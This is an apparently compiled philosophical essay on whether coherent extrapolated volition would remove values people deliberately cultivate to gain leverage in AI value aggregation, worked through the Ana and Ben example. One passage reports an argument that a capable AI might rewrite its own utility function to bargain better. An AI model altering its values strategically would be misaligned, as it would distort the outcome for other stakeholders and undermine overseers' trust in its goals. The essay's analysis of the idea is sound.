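# Whether idealized extrapolation of a person's values would remove commitments adopted for bargaining advantage

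## Extrapolated values and values adopted for advantage

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about the goal that designers should give to an AI far more capable than any human. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that such an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and were more as they wish to be, and should act where those wishes agree. It would do this instead of following people's literal instructions or a fixed list of moral rules. An extrapolation procedure is any rule of this kind, which takes a person as they are and works out what they would want with better knowledge, reasoning and self-understanding. The idealized self is the hypothetical person the procedure describes.

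People's idealized selves may still disagree, so a proposal like CEV needs a second step that settles disagreements by bargaining, voting or adding up how much each person cares. Many of these methods favour people who find every compromise intolerable, so anyone who expects an AI to consult their idealized self has some reason to become hard to satisfy beforehand. If their idealized self still holds the values they adopted for advantage, they gain a larger share of the future by changing what they want, and otherwise the effort is wasted.

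### How extrapolation works

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision and says that Fred's volition is for box B, because Fred wanted the box with the diamond all along. Giving him box A would honour his request without helping him. We add a single fact to what Fred knows and ask what he would then choose, an extrapolation so slight that most people would not notice making it. A harder question for Fred is what the code of a benevolent AI should look like, if he comes from a people who have never heard of AI. He would need years of education before he could answer, and would have to face moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. He might change so much in the process that today's Fred would not recognize him.

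The definition of CEV lists four improvements. "Knew more" corrects false beliefs, as in the example of the boxes. "Thought faster", which also includes thinking better, covers what people would find with more reflection, such as a simpler way to reach a banana than the ropes and sticks they had planned to use. "Were more the people we wished we were" takes account of people's wishes about their own character. "Had grown up farther together" means that the idealized selves develop in one another's company, since people don't grow up in isolation.

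The clause about the people we wished we were matters most for what follows, and Yudkowsky again uses Fred as the example. Fred intends to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, and the stated reason is a rationalization. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If he hated Steve less, Fred would repudiate the plan in horror, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Extrapolation can therefore discard something that a person sincerely wants at the moment.

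Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia-style page on the proposal, gives a milder example of the same kind. A man campaigns to outlaw green shoes and deceives himself that he does it out of the goodness of his heart. If he were shown a printout of his own emotions, he would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change his mind. Someone who deliberately acquired a value for gain may already know their motive, so being shown it may not change their mind.

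Yudkowsky explains that, in principle, the procedure approximates what would happen if someone upgraded a person's mind by adding new knowledge, having them think for a year, and letting them grow up for another fifty years to see what they then believed. The AI would start from a readout of the person's brain or a good model of their mind. Lying to the AI about one's values to gain an advantage should therefore achieve little, because the AI does not depend on what people tell it. But the readout would describe the mind as it was at the time, including anything the person had already done to change it.

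CEV also gives people a reason to care strongly. In the 2004 text, a muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Arbital presents such weighting as a protection, since vegans who care intensely about animals could prevail over a majority that cares little either way. Anyone else who managed to care as intensely could prevail in the same way. Yudkowsky mentioned the danger only in passing, in answer to a reader's question. He wrote that he would enjoy knowing his own choices had played a part in the extrapolation, but not in any way that would tempt him to manipulate his extrapolated vote.

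No one has yet turned CEV into a working procedure. *Position* (2026), which defends a more modest target for AI, objects that CEV cannot start without solving the whole extrapolation problem. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a historical forerunner and does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to any coherent endpoint. The effect of extrapolation on a value adopted for advantage therefore depends on how the procedure is defined, and there is no system we could run to find out.

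### Fanatics who mean it

The question is implicit in an argument about one version of CEV, in which the idealized selves settle their differences in an imaginary parliament. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, had proposed such a parliament to help a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Delegates for the rival theories bargain and vote. To keep a bare majority from taking everything, they act as if an action's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, although the action with the most votes actually wins. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed a version based on this kind of proportional-chances voting. By then, the Arbital page had applied the idea to CEV, with delegates representing people instead of theories.

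In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg (2023) supposes that a few fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. Every person has a delegate who represents them perfectly, and the fanatics' delegates intend to vote for the maximum punishment. Since all the delegates reason as if the vote were a lottery, even these few votes seem to carry some chance of that punishment, and even a small chance is dreadful to a heretic. The fanatics would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. So the heretics' delegates agree to vote for a lesser punishment if the fanatics' delegates do too, and the lesser punishment wins.

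In Cederborg's illustration, the heretics accept an outcome in which the AI creates 10<sup>15</sup> minds for each heretic, designs them so that this heretic will care about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10<sup>15</sup> subjective years. They accept it provided that a clever enough AI could think of something far worse. The effect can also arise with much smaller harms. In the discussion under the post, one reader points out that five people with two goods to share, cake and spanking, could end up with a poor result if one of them is a sadist. Cederborg adds the case of Steve, who wants everyone else to suffer but will drop the demand in return for a bonus that harms nobody, such as extra influence over distant galaxies. The more hateful Steve is, the bigger his bonus.

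Cederborg stipulates that the fanatics hold "a non strategic, normative, position", like the belief that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell. This is reasonable because he wants to show that the parliament fails even when extrapolation works perfectly. Yudkowsky accepted the argument, with much the same restriction, in a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023. He agreed that the parliament gives far too much power to people who "genuinely and not as a negotiating tactic" prefer to invert other people's values.

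In the note's example, 1% of the population would like to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If Heaven is worth 1 to the others and getting nothing is worth 0, Hell is worth −100. The delegates imagine that if their talks fail, a lottery will make a random person dictator. Assuming the other 99% agree among themselves, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to them, slightly worse than getting nothing. Their delegates would therefore rather give up every resource in the universe than let the lottery go ahead, and the 1% would take the entire future. If Hell were only 50 times as bad, the lottery would be worth 0.49 to the majority, and the 1% could extract roughly half the resources.

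This argument works only if the fanatics are sincere. If they were pretending, their delegates would still represent what they actually want, so a pretender who won the imaginary lottery would not create Hell. At worst, he would keep everything for himself and leave the rest with nothing. The majority would then expect 0.99 from the lottery, and the pretenders' threat would be worth one hundredth of Heaven.

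Yet neither text defines the line it draws between genuine preferences and others. A person who hates heretics because he grew up in a creed that hates them plainly has a genuine preference, and one who only says he hates them does not. The unclear case is a person who saw how the parliament would work and deliberately taught himself to hate heretics. He qualifies if "genuinely" means that he really has the preference now, but not if it means that he didn't adopt it as a tactic. In the later discussion, Cederborg says that most influence would go to whoever has the most "reflectively stable" determination to hurt others, meaning a determination that survives the person's own scrutiny. This may not settle the case, since a hatred that someone cultivated on purpose might survive scrutiny as well as one he inherited.

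### Ana, Ben and the compromise

Even a very simple way of adding up what people want will produce this incentive, without hatred or a parliament. In *CEV-inspired models*, Armstrong (2011) complained that people argued about CEV without any explicit model of it, and offered a deliberately crude one as a starting point. The AI first predicts what each person would choose in a range of hypothetical situations. Where the choices conflict, it predicts how the person would resolve the conflict if asked. The result is a utility function for each person, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the person values it. Because these numbers have no natural unit, Armstrong scales them so that the best the AI could do for a person counts as 1 and the worst as 0. The AI then adds the functions together and picks the outcome with the highest sum.

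Suppose Ana and Ben face four possible outcomes. X is Ana's favourite, Y is Ben's, M is a compromise, and neither of them wants Z.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Sum | Ana after the change | Sum after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| M | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With Ana and Ben's original values, M wins with a sum of 1.3. If Ana comes to see the compromise as worthless and rates M at 0, its sum drops to 0.7 and X wins with 1.2. By her original values, the outcome's worth to Ana rises from 0.6 to 1, a gain of 0.4, while its worth to Ben falls from 0.7 to 0.2.

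Ana did not have to lower her rating of M all the way to zero. M loses to X as soon as her rating of M falls below 0.5, so a drop from 0.6 to 0.49 would have worked just as well. She needed only to sour slightly on a compromise she already had mixed feelings about, not to become a fanatic. To undo the advantage, an extrapolation procedure would have to bring her rating back up to at least 0.5. If it raised the rating from zero to only 0.4, Ana would still get X.

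A commenter under Armstrong's post pointed out that people who expect this treatment have an incentive to "clip or flatten the ends" of their utility functions, which makes the slope steeper around the result they expect to get. Ana does this at the bottom of her scale. Before the change, she valued M well above Y. Afterwards, M, Y and Z are all equally worthless to her, and her whole scale lies between M and X, the range in dispute. The commenter was referring to modifying one's utility function rather than lying about it. Replies in the thread suggest discounting changes made for strategic reasons.

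Z affects the result because it sets the bottom of Ben's scale. Without it, X would be the worst outcome for Ben and would fall from 0.2 to 0, and Ana's change of heart would only bring X level with Y. Another commenter found this feature odd. If Alice and Bob both like cookies and Bob also hates whippings, Armstrong's method gives Alice more cookies, even though no one will ever be whipped. Because an outcome that will never happen can affect who gets what, people have even more to gain from changing their likes and dislikes.

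Other scales have the same problem, sometimes in a worse form. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) examines a method that gives every person's utilities the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. In its example, Bob values exactly one option and finds all the others equally worthless. If there are N options, the scaling puts Bob's one good option about √N above the rest. For an ordinary person who finds half the options good and half bad, the gap between good and bad is 2. Bob therefore outvotes n such people who all oppose him when N is larger than about 4n². For eight billion people, that is some 2.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> options, and an AI choosing among all possible arrangements of the world has far more than that. Bob does not hold his values for strategic reasons, but a person who understood the arithmetic would have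 a strong reason to want values like his.

Cederborg's 2023 post also proposes a repair for the parliament. The AI would ignore a preference about Steve unless it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of counting it. The rule depends on whom a preference is about, not on whether it is sincere, so it would keep the fanatics' hatred from counting whatever its origin. It does much less about Ana, who doesn't want anything done to Ben. She just no longer likes M, and a rule against unwelcome preferences about other people doesn't obviously apply to that.

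### Four ways to a zero

The table doesn't show how Ana's value for M went from 0.6 to 0, and what extrapolation might do depends greatly on how that happened. Her value may not have changed at all. She may be telling everyone that M is worthless to her while privately she would be fairly content with it. This is a bluff, a claim to a value that she doesn't have. A procedure that relied on people's statements would use the false 0, but one that reads minds, as CEV would, would find 0.6 and choose M.

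Ana might instead resolve never to accept M, however much she loses by refusing, and bind herself with a public vow. She still thinks M is worth 0.6 and may well regret the vow. This is a policy commitment, a plan not to yield that leaves her terminal values unchanged. (A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something a person wants only for what it brings.) The vow is real, and a mind-reading AI would find it. It should make no difference in Armstrong's sum, because the sum includes only what she values. It might matter a good deal in a parliament if her delegate adopted the vow along with her values.

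The case is different if Ana deliberately changes her own values. After reading about the AI's method of adding, she starts spending time with people who despise compromise and reading only what they write. After a few years, M disgusts her, and she would do nothing for it even if no AI were reading her mind. She now has an adopted value, which is a terminal value that a person really holds but set out to acquire for an instrumental reason, because holding it would give them an advantage. The AI that reads her mind correctly finds that she gives M a value of 0.

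Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that a highly capable AI might have an instrumental drive to alter its own utility function, because doing so would make it better at cooperating and bargaining. Such an agent could presumably make the change by rewriting a file, whereas Ana needs friends, books and several years to change her values, and may not succeed.

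Lastly, Ana may come to endorse the change she made in herself. She would turn down a pill that restored her old tolerance of M, and she wants the AI to count her disgust in full. Her disgust is then an entrenched value, meaning an adopted value that the person wants to keep and have counted. This is a harder case for CEV than a bare adopted value, because CEV counts only those desires that a person would want it to count. A bare adopted value might trouble its owner much as Fred's hatred troubled him, but Ana wants her disgust to count.

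### What hangs on the answer

Suppose first that extrapolation removes Ana's new value and restores her 0.6. M wins with 1.3, after she has spent years learning to loathe that outcome. By her original values, she is no worse off than if she had never changed them. By her present values, she gets 0 instead of a possible 1, and she could fairly complain that the AI has acted for the person she used to be. But people who knew in advance that this would happen would have no reason to try what she did.

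If extrapolation keeps the value, X wins and the manoeuvre succeeds, so Ben has reason to copy it. Suppose he comes to find X as worthless as Ana finds M. X and Y then tie at 1.0, with M behind at 0.7. If the AI tosses a coin between X and Y, the toss is worth 0.5 to Ana and 0.6 to Ben by their original values. M would have given them 0.6 and 0.7, so both have lost by responding to a real incentive. M would win again if Ana went back to rating it at 0.6, and she would do that if she were bluffing. But her values really have changed and she now finds M worthless, so she prefers the coin toss.

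This may be a reason to have the AI strip out such values, but doing so could also undo changes of mind that people had good reason to make. A second woman might have the same numbers as Ana but never have heard of the AI's method. She lowered her rating of M from 0.6 to 0 because she learned what M would do to a place she loves. A procedure that put her back to 0.6 would give her the compromise because of an opinion she had good reason to abandon. The AI would have to treat the two women differently although they now want the same things to the same degree, and its only grounds for doing so would be how each woman came to rate M at 0.

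## The view that extrapolation removes strategic values

Perhaps the AI would never have to use the two women's histories to tell them apart. Extrapolation would separate them if Ana would drop her contempt for M once she knew more and thought better, while the other woman would keep her opinion. The case of Fred offers some support for this, because his hatred of Steve is real and Yudkowsky still leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Another argument comes from the philosopher Richard Brandt's test for telling rational desires from irrational ones. A further argument rests on the difference between a thing's merits and the advantages of having some attitude towards it.

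Any of these would remove a bluff, since an AI that could read Ana's mind would find no contempt to extrapolate. It is less clear what they imply about her vow, about contempt she has really come to feel, or about contempt she also wants to keep.

### What Fred finds out about himself

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred's wish to hate no one takes the form of a hope to become one of the celestial beings of pure energy that his people believe in. The AI predicts that the wish will grow stronger over the years, even after Fred learns that these beings are a myth.

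Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition, which leaves out the killing, "medium-distance". Fred would need a good deal of education and argument before he accepted it, but afterwards it would seem obvious to him. Yudkowsky suspects that if people could routinely modify their own minds, we would think of Fred's regret over his plan much as we think of his regret at opening the wrong box.

Exposing Fred's rationalization removes the killing only in combination with his belief about hatred and his wish to be free of it. If he thought hatred was an excellent reason for killing, he could read the same account of his own mind and carry on.

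People can also change their minds without having deceived themselves. LessWrong's page on extrapolated volition as a theory of what is right gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family. A long talk about what revenge does to civilizations might persuade this person to give it up because they hadn't thought about where revenge leads, even if everything they believed about the Capulets was true.

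Ana may resemble Fred. People who spend years among others who despise compromise tend to pick up their reasons, and she may now tell herself that she looked into M and found it contemptible. If she also believes that nobody should despise things for profit, seeing a printout of her own motives could shake her badly. Some of her friends' reasons may also be false, and learning this could weaken her contempt. So extrapolation has a fair chance of removing an adopted value from someone who has forgotten, or never admitted, how she came by it.

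But suppose Ana remembers exactly what she did and sees nothing wrong with it. She has no false belief about M and no cover story, so she learns nothing from the printout. A Capulet-style talk about how Ben may copy her and leave them both with the coin toss would have been an excellent argument against starting. But it gives her no reason to go back, because she now prefers the coin toss to M.

Her vow is more open to correction, because it depends on a belief that refusing M will benefit her. That belief is false under Armstrong's method, so a better-informed Ana would drop the vow. But the belief may well be true in a parliament where her delegate inherits the vow.

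A defender of the 0.6 might try another argument from LessWrong's page, which considers a pill that would make you want to kill people. The pill wouldn't make killing right, only make you want something that isn't right, because on this theory "right" refers to what extrapolation would yield from your actual mind, not from the mind the pill would give you. Ana's years of reading were like a slow pill, and before she began she could have said that they would only make her want the wrong thing. But the page ties what is right to each person at a single moment. The new Ana can say the same about a pill that would restore her old tolerance, so the argument protects the 0.6 only if the AI reads Ana's mind before she changes it.

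### Brandt's test

Ana knew how she came to despise M, but knowing a fact isn't the same as having it vividly in mind. Brandt emphasized this difference in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He wanted to replace talk about what is good with talk about what people would desire if facts and logic had influenced them as much as possible. To find out what they would desire, he proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett points out in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the name is misleading, because Brandt did not mean any actual school of therapy. He took from therapists only the practice of facing facts.

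The procedure deals with intrinsic desires and aversions, meaning those that would persist if the person stopped thinking about any consequences. Ana's vow does not express an intrinsic aversion to M, because she would settle for M if she stopped thinking about what the vow might win for her. Her adopted contempt, however, would remain even then.

The person next brings the relevant information to mind, repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Only this information may influence the person's desires, so Brandt rules out anyone's prestige, evaluative language, external rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. He calls a desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would not. By "rational" he means only that it isn't irrational to have the desire.

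Brandt had psychological reasons for expecting some desires to fade, which Adrian Piper describes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. We come to like many things because we met them together with something pleasant. We can stop liking them when we meet them with something unpleasant, or when the pleasant thing stops accompanying them and they eventually lose their appeal. The method that matters most to Brandt is discrimination, in which we remind ourselves how a particular thing differs from others that resemble it.

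Piper gives examples of the four sorts of desire that Brandt thought mistaken:

- A man wants to be a stockbroker because he thinks his parents want him to be financially secure for life, and then learns that they care more about whether he is happy.
- Someone dislikes a low-prestige occupation that they have never tried, because of advertising or the prejudices of their culture, although they might find it satisfying.
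- After one dog has bitten her, a woman assumes that all dogs are apt to bite.
- A childhood of poverty leaves someone with a drive to accumulate wealth.

Ana's contempt looks most like the dislike of the low-prestige job, since she got it from friends and books without having lived under M. It may also partly resemble the dog bite case, if her friends talk mainly about the worst compromises they have known. Brandt's procedure would have her picture M repeatedly and in detail, away from anyone who sneers at it. She would think about an ordinary day under M, which of her complaints are really about other deals, and whatever she used to value at 0.6. Some of the contempt might well wear off, because she learned it as an adult through steady effort and may need to be around people who share it to keep it up.

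If Ana's contempt doesn't wear off, though, Brandt has to call it rational. He accepted this consequence, writing that some desires may resist extinction because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and that by his definition "these qualify as rational". Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. It would mean that a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger has a rational desire to eat, and that an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends has a rational desire to drink. One could reply that these people have not really appreciated the facts, but Sennett regards that as speculation at best and begging the question at worst. Similarly, if Ana's contempt survived, we could not conclude from that alone that she had failed to picture M vividly enough.

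Piper doubts that even the desires in Brandt's own examples would fade. Someone who reflects on an impoverished childhood may want wealth all the more, and may see the memory as a reason to congratulate themselves. Or the desire may have become so much a part of their character that nothing will change it. Ana could look back on her years of effort with similar satisfaction. In the same chapter, *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper argues that Brandt ends up distinguishing psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. Ana's contempt might be psychologically healthy even if it began as a strategy.

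Brandt's rules also have an odd gap, because they forbid certain influences during the test but not in the life before it. Ana acquired her contempt through those influences: her friends' prestige, their scornful language and the prospect of a reward. LessWrong's page similarly lets extrapolation use valid arguments but not, for example, a rotating spiral that hacks the viewer's brain. This limits what the AI may show Ana but doesn't address the influences she has already exposed herself to.

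Sennett suggests a different classification, in which desires are irrational if the procedure alters them, rational if it creates or strengthens them, and non-rational if it leaves them untouched. If the procedure left Ana's contempt unchanged, the contempt would be non-rational, and an AI could decline to count it. But the procedure might also leave Ben's liking for Y unchanged, along with most people's taste in music. An AI that counted only the desires that facts create or strengthen would also exclude many desires that have nothing to do with strategy.

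Brandt's definition applies to entrenched values in the same way as to any others. Ana's contempt passes or fails by the same test whether or not she wants to keep it, although she may be less cooperative if she does.

### The demon and the saucer of mud

Ana took up her contempt for M without having learned anything bad about M. This is the most suspicious fact about her contempt, and the argument so far has not depended on it. Suppose a demon will punish you severely unless you admire a saucer of mud for its own sake. You would have a strong reason to make yourself admire it, by hypnosis if necessary, but the mud would be no more admirable than before. The philosopher Roger Crisp used a saucer of mud this way in a 2000 book review.

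The demon poses a problem for an influential theory of value. As Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen explain in *The Strike of the Demon* (2004), this theory holds that a thing is valuable if it is fitting to favour it. If "fitting" only means that there is reason to favour the thing, the demon's threat makes mud valuable, which is absurd. They sometimes call this the problem of conflation. Philosophers now usually say that the threat is a reason of the wrong kind, meaning one that shows that an attitude would be useful, not that its object merits it.

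In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) calls a reason for wanting something "object-given" if it comes from facts about the thing we want. The usual contrast is with state-given reasons, which come from the benefits of wanting it. In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen gives the example that if your sincere admiration for Kim Jong-un would somehow save a hundred dissidents, it might be appropriate for you to admire him, but he would not be admirable.

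In Ana's case, the AI's method of adding has the same role as the demon. She gains by despising M, but M itself hasn't changed since she rated it 0.6. The other woman lowered her rating because she learned something about M, namely what it would do to a place she loves. An idealized self that responded only to the merits of outcomes would therefore restore Ana's rating to 0.6 and leave the other woman's at 0. Someone designing the procedure would presumably want this result, which neither fuller knowledge nor Brandt's test could guarantee.

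The argument may also work against entrenched contempt. If Ana wants to keep her contempt because she thinks M deserves it, she will find on reflection that M doesn't. The case is less simple if she wants to keep it because it is useful. Kauppinen mentions philosophers who hold that supposed reasons of the wrong kind for an attitude are really good reasons for wanting to have it. On that account, Ana has no reason to despise M but quite a good reason to want to. The argument doesn't apply to her vow at all, because usefulness is an ordinary reason for making a vow.

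The two kinds of reason are also harder to distinguish than the saucer of mud example suggests. Kauppinen credits Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen with showing that object-given reasons can be of the wrong kind too. For instance, we could describe M as an outcome that Ana benefits from despising, which makes the advantage look like a fact about M.

Kauppinen takes another way to draw the line from Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson. Emotions present things as being a certain way, and they are unfitting if things are not that way. Envy, for example, presents a rival as having a desirable possession. Contempt presumably presents its object as base or worthless, so Ana's contempt is unfitting if M is neither. But Kauppinen doubts that a desire presents its object as anything, except perhaps as good, which would make the theory circular. This matters because Ana didn't need contempt to get X. She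 could have merely cooled towards M, from 0.6 to 0.49, and it would then be hard to say what she was getting wrong about M.

The more basic problem is that the argument needs a standard of merit that doesn't come from anyone's desires. Parfit thinks there is one, because in his view facts about the things we want can give us reasons to want them for their own sake. He opposes desire-based theories, which say that our desires provide all our reasons for acting and that we can have no such reasons for our most basic desires, but he says these theories are now the most widely accepted. A subjectivist who holds one can agree that Ana's reason for cultivating the contempt was of the wrong kind. But if Ana valued M for its own sake, then on this view she had no reason of the right kind for the 0.6 either, so merit can't decide between what she wanted before and what she wants now.

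An AI following CEV probably could not use Parfit's standard. LessWrong's page rejects the idea that actions and events carry an irreducible tag of rightness for our brains to perceive, and equates what is right with the result of the extrapolation. Someone who accepts this can't appeal to the real merits of M to settle how Ana should be extrapolated. Ana may care, as many people do, whether her attitudes fit their objects. If so, her contempt would fail her own standards, much as Fred's hatred fails his. But the outcome would then depend once again on what Ana happens to believe.

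Kauppinen offers subjectivists a different reason for idealizing. The philosopher David Enoch asked why they consult idealized responses at all, if there is no independent truth for better responses to track. Kauppinen answers, following David Hume and Adam Smith, that acting on our immediate attitudes causes practical problems, and that we solve them by discounting responses people have in certain circumstances. The race between Ana and Ben, which ends badly for both, is one such problem. People who foresaw it could agree to discount attitudes adopted for bargaining advantage, without needing to know what M deserves. But the contempt would then disappear because they had decided to exclude it, not because Ana had reflected and changed her mind.

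### Whether Ana would welcome reflection

The idea that rational people have reason to examine their values has some mathematical support. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), London and Mohseni prove that, under certain conditions, someone who examines their values before acting can expect to do better. Their theorem parallels I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information about the world can't lower a rational agent's expected utility.

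London and Mohseni have the agent take an option A that currently looks best and distinguish two more specific versions of it. A weekend away might turn out to mean a weekend by the sea or one in the mountains. Call the values that the agent will place on the two versions after thinking about them u₁ and u₂, and let q be the probability of the first version given that the agent takes A. The first condition of the theorem is a reflection principle:

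U₀(A) = E[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂]

The first condition is that the value the agent places on A now, U₀(A), equals the value they expect to place on it, on average, after closer thought. The second is that the agent thinks the two versions might differ in value. The proof is that someone who can tell the versions apart can choose the better one, which is always worth at least as much as their average, and more if they differ in value.

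Suppose the weekend is worth 0.6 and the two versions are equally likely. The agent thinks there is an even chance that both will be worth 0.6, and otherwise one will be worth 0.8 and the other 0.4. The average is 0.6 in either case, but the agent expects to end up with 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7.

Reflection can help people in conflict too. London and Mohseni imagine an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. When they think about why they want it, they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have everything they care about. In a bargaining model where the parties choose the deal with the largest product of their gains, both can expect to benefit from reflection if it might reveal that they care about different parts of what they are dividing. In the most favourable case, each party's payoff doubles. This gives some support to the hope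 that people will get more by understanding their values than by hardening them.

But the theorem doesn't cover values that someone holds for leverage. London and Mohseni write that the changes they model arise "not from preference transformation" but from adding precision to commitments the agent already endorses. Moving Ana from contempt back to tolerance would transform her preferences.

The reflection principle is also hard to reconcile with the view that extrapolation predictably removes such values. If Ana rates M at 0 and thinks there is an even chance that reflection would restore her rating of 0.6, her expected rating after reflection is 0.3, which violates the principle. If she satisfies it, she doesn't expect reflection to make M look better on average. On Armstrong's scale, 0 is the worst the AI could do for her, so no version of M can be worth less. Versions that average 0 must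 then all be worth exactly 0, and she can't expect to find a difference between them.

Ana would have little reason to welcome scrutiny that did remove her contempt, since she would then lose X. In London and Mohseni's bargaining model, the players find out how much they care about each part of what they are dividing, but none of them is in Ana's position, because none has arranged to care more about one part in order to get a better deal.

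Reflection could still defeat a milder version of the manoeuvre without changing what Ana values. Suppose she has let her rating of M slip only to 0.49, and on closer thought she distinguishes two equally likely versions of M, which she rates at 0.69 and 0.29. If Ben rates both at 0.7, the first version totals 1.39 and beats X's 1.2. But in the theorem the agent chooses among the versions, whereas here the AI chooses for both Ana and Ben. Ana gets 0.69 instead of 1, so if she foresaw this, she would do better not to think about M too closely.

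## The view that an adopted value is as real as any other

If Ana's contempt for M survives reflection, the only remaining objection to it is how she acquired it. One view is that this doesn't matter. A bluff or a vow still wouldn't count as one of her values, but contempt she has really come to feel would be as much hers as her taste in music, and the AI should record it without further question.

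The main argument for this view is that Ana's history is ordinary. People often start caring about something because it is useful and keep caring after it stops being useful. Some feelings we think of as moral may also exist because they helped our ancestors get their way.

### Means that become ends

The philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that money is no more desirable in itself than a heap of glittering pebbles. People at first want it only for what it will buy, but many come to want it for its own sake, and their desire to own it can keep growing while their desire to spend it fades. Mill's explanation is that we associate money so closely with the things we enjoy that we begin to want the money too. He thought the same happens with power and fame, although these also give some pleasure directly.

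Mill needed this account because he believed that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, yet people plainly want other things, such as virtue. He replied that people first want virtue as a means to pleasure and a protection from pain, and that it later becomes part of their happiness. He was also content for people to bring this about on purpose. He thought we could strengthen someone's will to do right by getting them to associate doing right with pleasure and doing wrong with pain, until they do right out of habit, without thinking of pleasure or pain. We want this habit partly because other people need to be able to rely on us. If an honest woman's parents had practical reasons for teaching her honesty, few would say that her honesty isn't really hers.

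Habit could also change Ana's vow. Mill observes that when a purpose has become habitual, we often desire a thing only because we will it. Ana might at first refuse M as a matter of policy and, after enough refusals, come to dislike it.

Mill tolerated acquired desires, such as the love of money or power, only up to the point where they did more harm than good to the general happiness. Ana's contempt would probably fail this test, since she cultivated it to get a larger share at Ben's expense. But Mill also thought that people who want something for its own sake are unhappy if they fail to get it, so now that Ana has the contempt, choosing M would cause her some real unhappiness. Mill would have to count that unhappiness even if he blamed her for acquiring the contempt.

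In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued more broadly that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then work independently of them, just as a tree grows from a seed that no longer feeds it. The remaining tie is "historical, not functional". In one example, a man goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a wealthy banker, and still craves the sea. In another, a musician masters his instrument because someone insulted his playing. He now plays too well to be insulted, yet he loves the instrument more than anything else in the world.

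Some of the people Allport describes start from motives that look as calculating as Ana's. A student chooses a subject to please his parents, or because the class meets at a convenient hour, and becomes absorbed in it for life. A mother who didn't want her child looks after him because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes he will support her in old age. She comes to love him, and stands by him even if he becomes a criminal and drains her savings. An AI that restored her original indifference would hardly be correcting a mistake.

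Allport also gives a reason to doubt that Ana would change if she saw a printout of her motives. He cites W. E. Leonard, who traced an intense phobia to a fright from a locomotive. Knowing the source gave Leonard no relief, and he could not explain why he was still afraid.

How a means turns into an end is less clear. The psychologist Robert Woodworth had proposed that activities we learn to reach a goal can become drives themselves. William McDougall objected that adults have learned to walk and dress, yet nobody feels driven to do these things for their own sake. Allport accepted the point and amended the theory, so that only unfinished activities supply a drive. Someone learning to drive a car is eager to do it, but an experienced driver just wants to get somewhere. Art, science, religion and love are never finished, so they can hold people's interest for life. In support, he cited experiments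 in which people interrupted in a task went back to it even against considerable opposition.

This mechanism fits some versions of Ana better than others. If she has thrown herself into a campaign against compromise, she will always have another compromise to fight. But if her rating of M has merely slipped from 0.6 to 0.49, she has no such project to sustain the change, and Allport's theory gives no particular reason for it to last once the reward has gone. Much of his evidence is also anecdotal or comes from animals. In one study, rats whose ears had been irritated with a chemical were still scratching a month later, when a microscope showed no remaining irritation. This is weak evidence that people can pick a value and come to hold it. Experiments on attitude change are better evidence.

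Allport's examples of independent motives also include tics, phobias and a drinker's recurrent craving for alcohol. These are as independent of their origins as the musician's love of his instrument, but most people who have them would be glad to lose them. So a motive's independence shows that it exists, but not whether an AI should act on it. Under CEV, that depends on whether the person wants the motive to count. Presumably the musician does and Leonard doesn't, regardless of how their motives began.

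### Anger, guilt and insulting offers

A critic might accept all this and still object to values that people hold for their usefulness in bargaining. But this objection may exclude far more than Ana's contempt.

Suppose two people have $10 to divide. One proposes a split, and if the other refuses it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money will take $1, so she will be offered $1. A responder whose sense of fairness is known to make her angry enough to refuse $1 and get nothing will be offered closer to $5. Her anger must be real for this to work, because a proposer who expected her to calm down and take the dollar would offer her only that.

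Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked whether a purely self-interested person would choose to have a conscience. He begins his answer with blushing, which may give away a lie and cause great embarrassment. But where trust matters, being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage. Frank had in mind problems that people can solve only by binding themselves to do things they will later not want to do.

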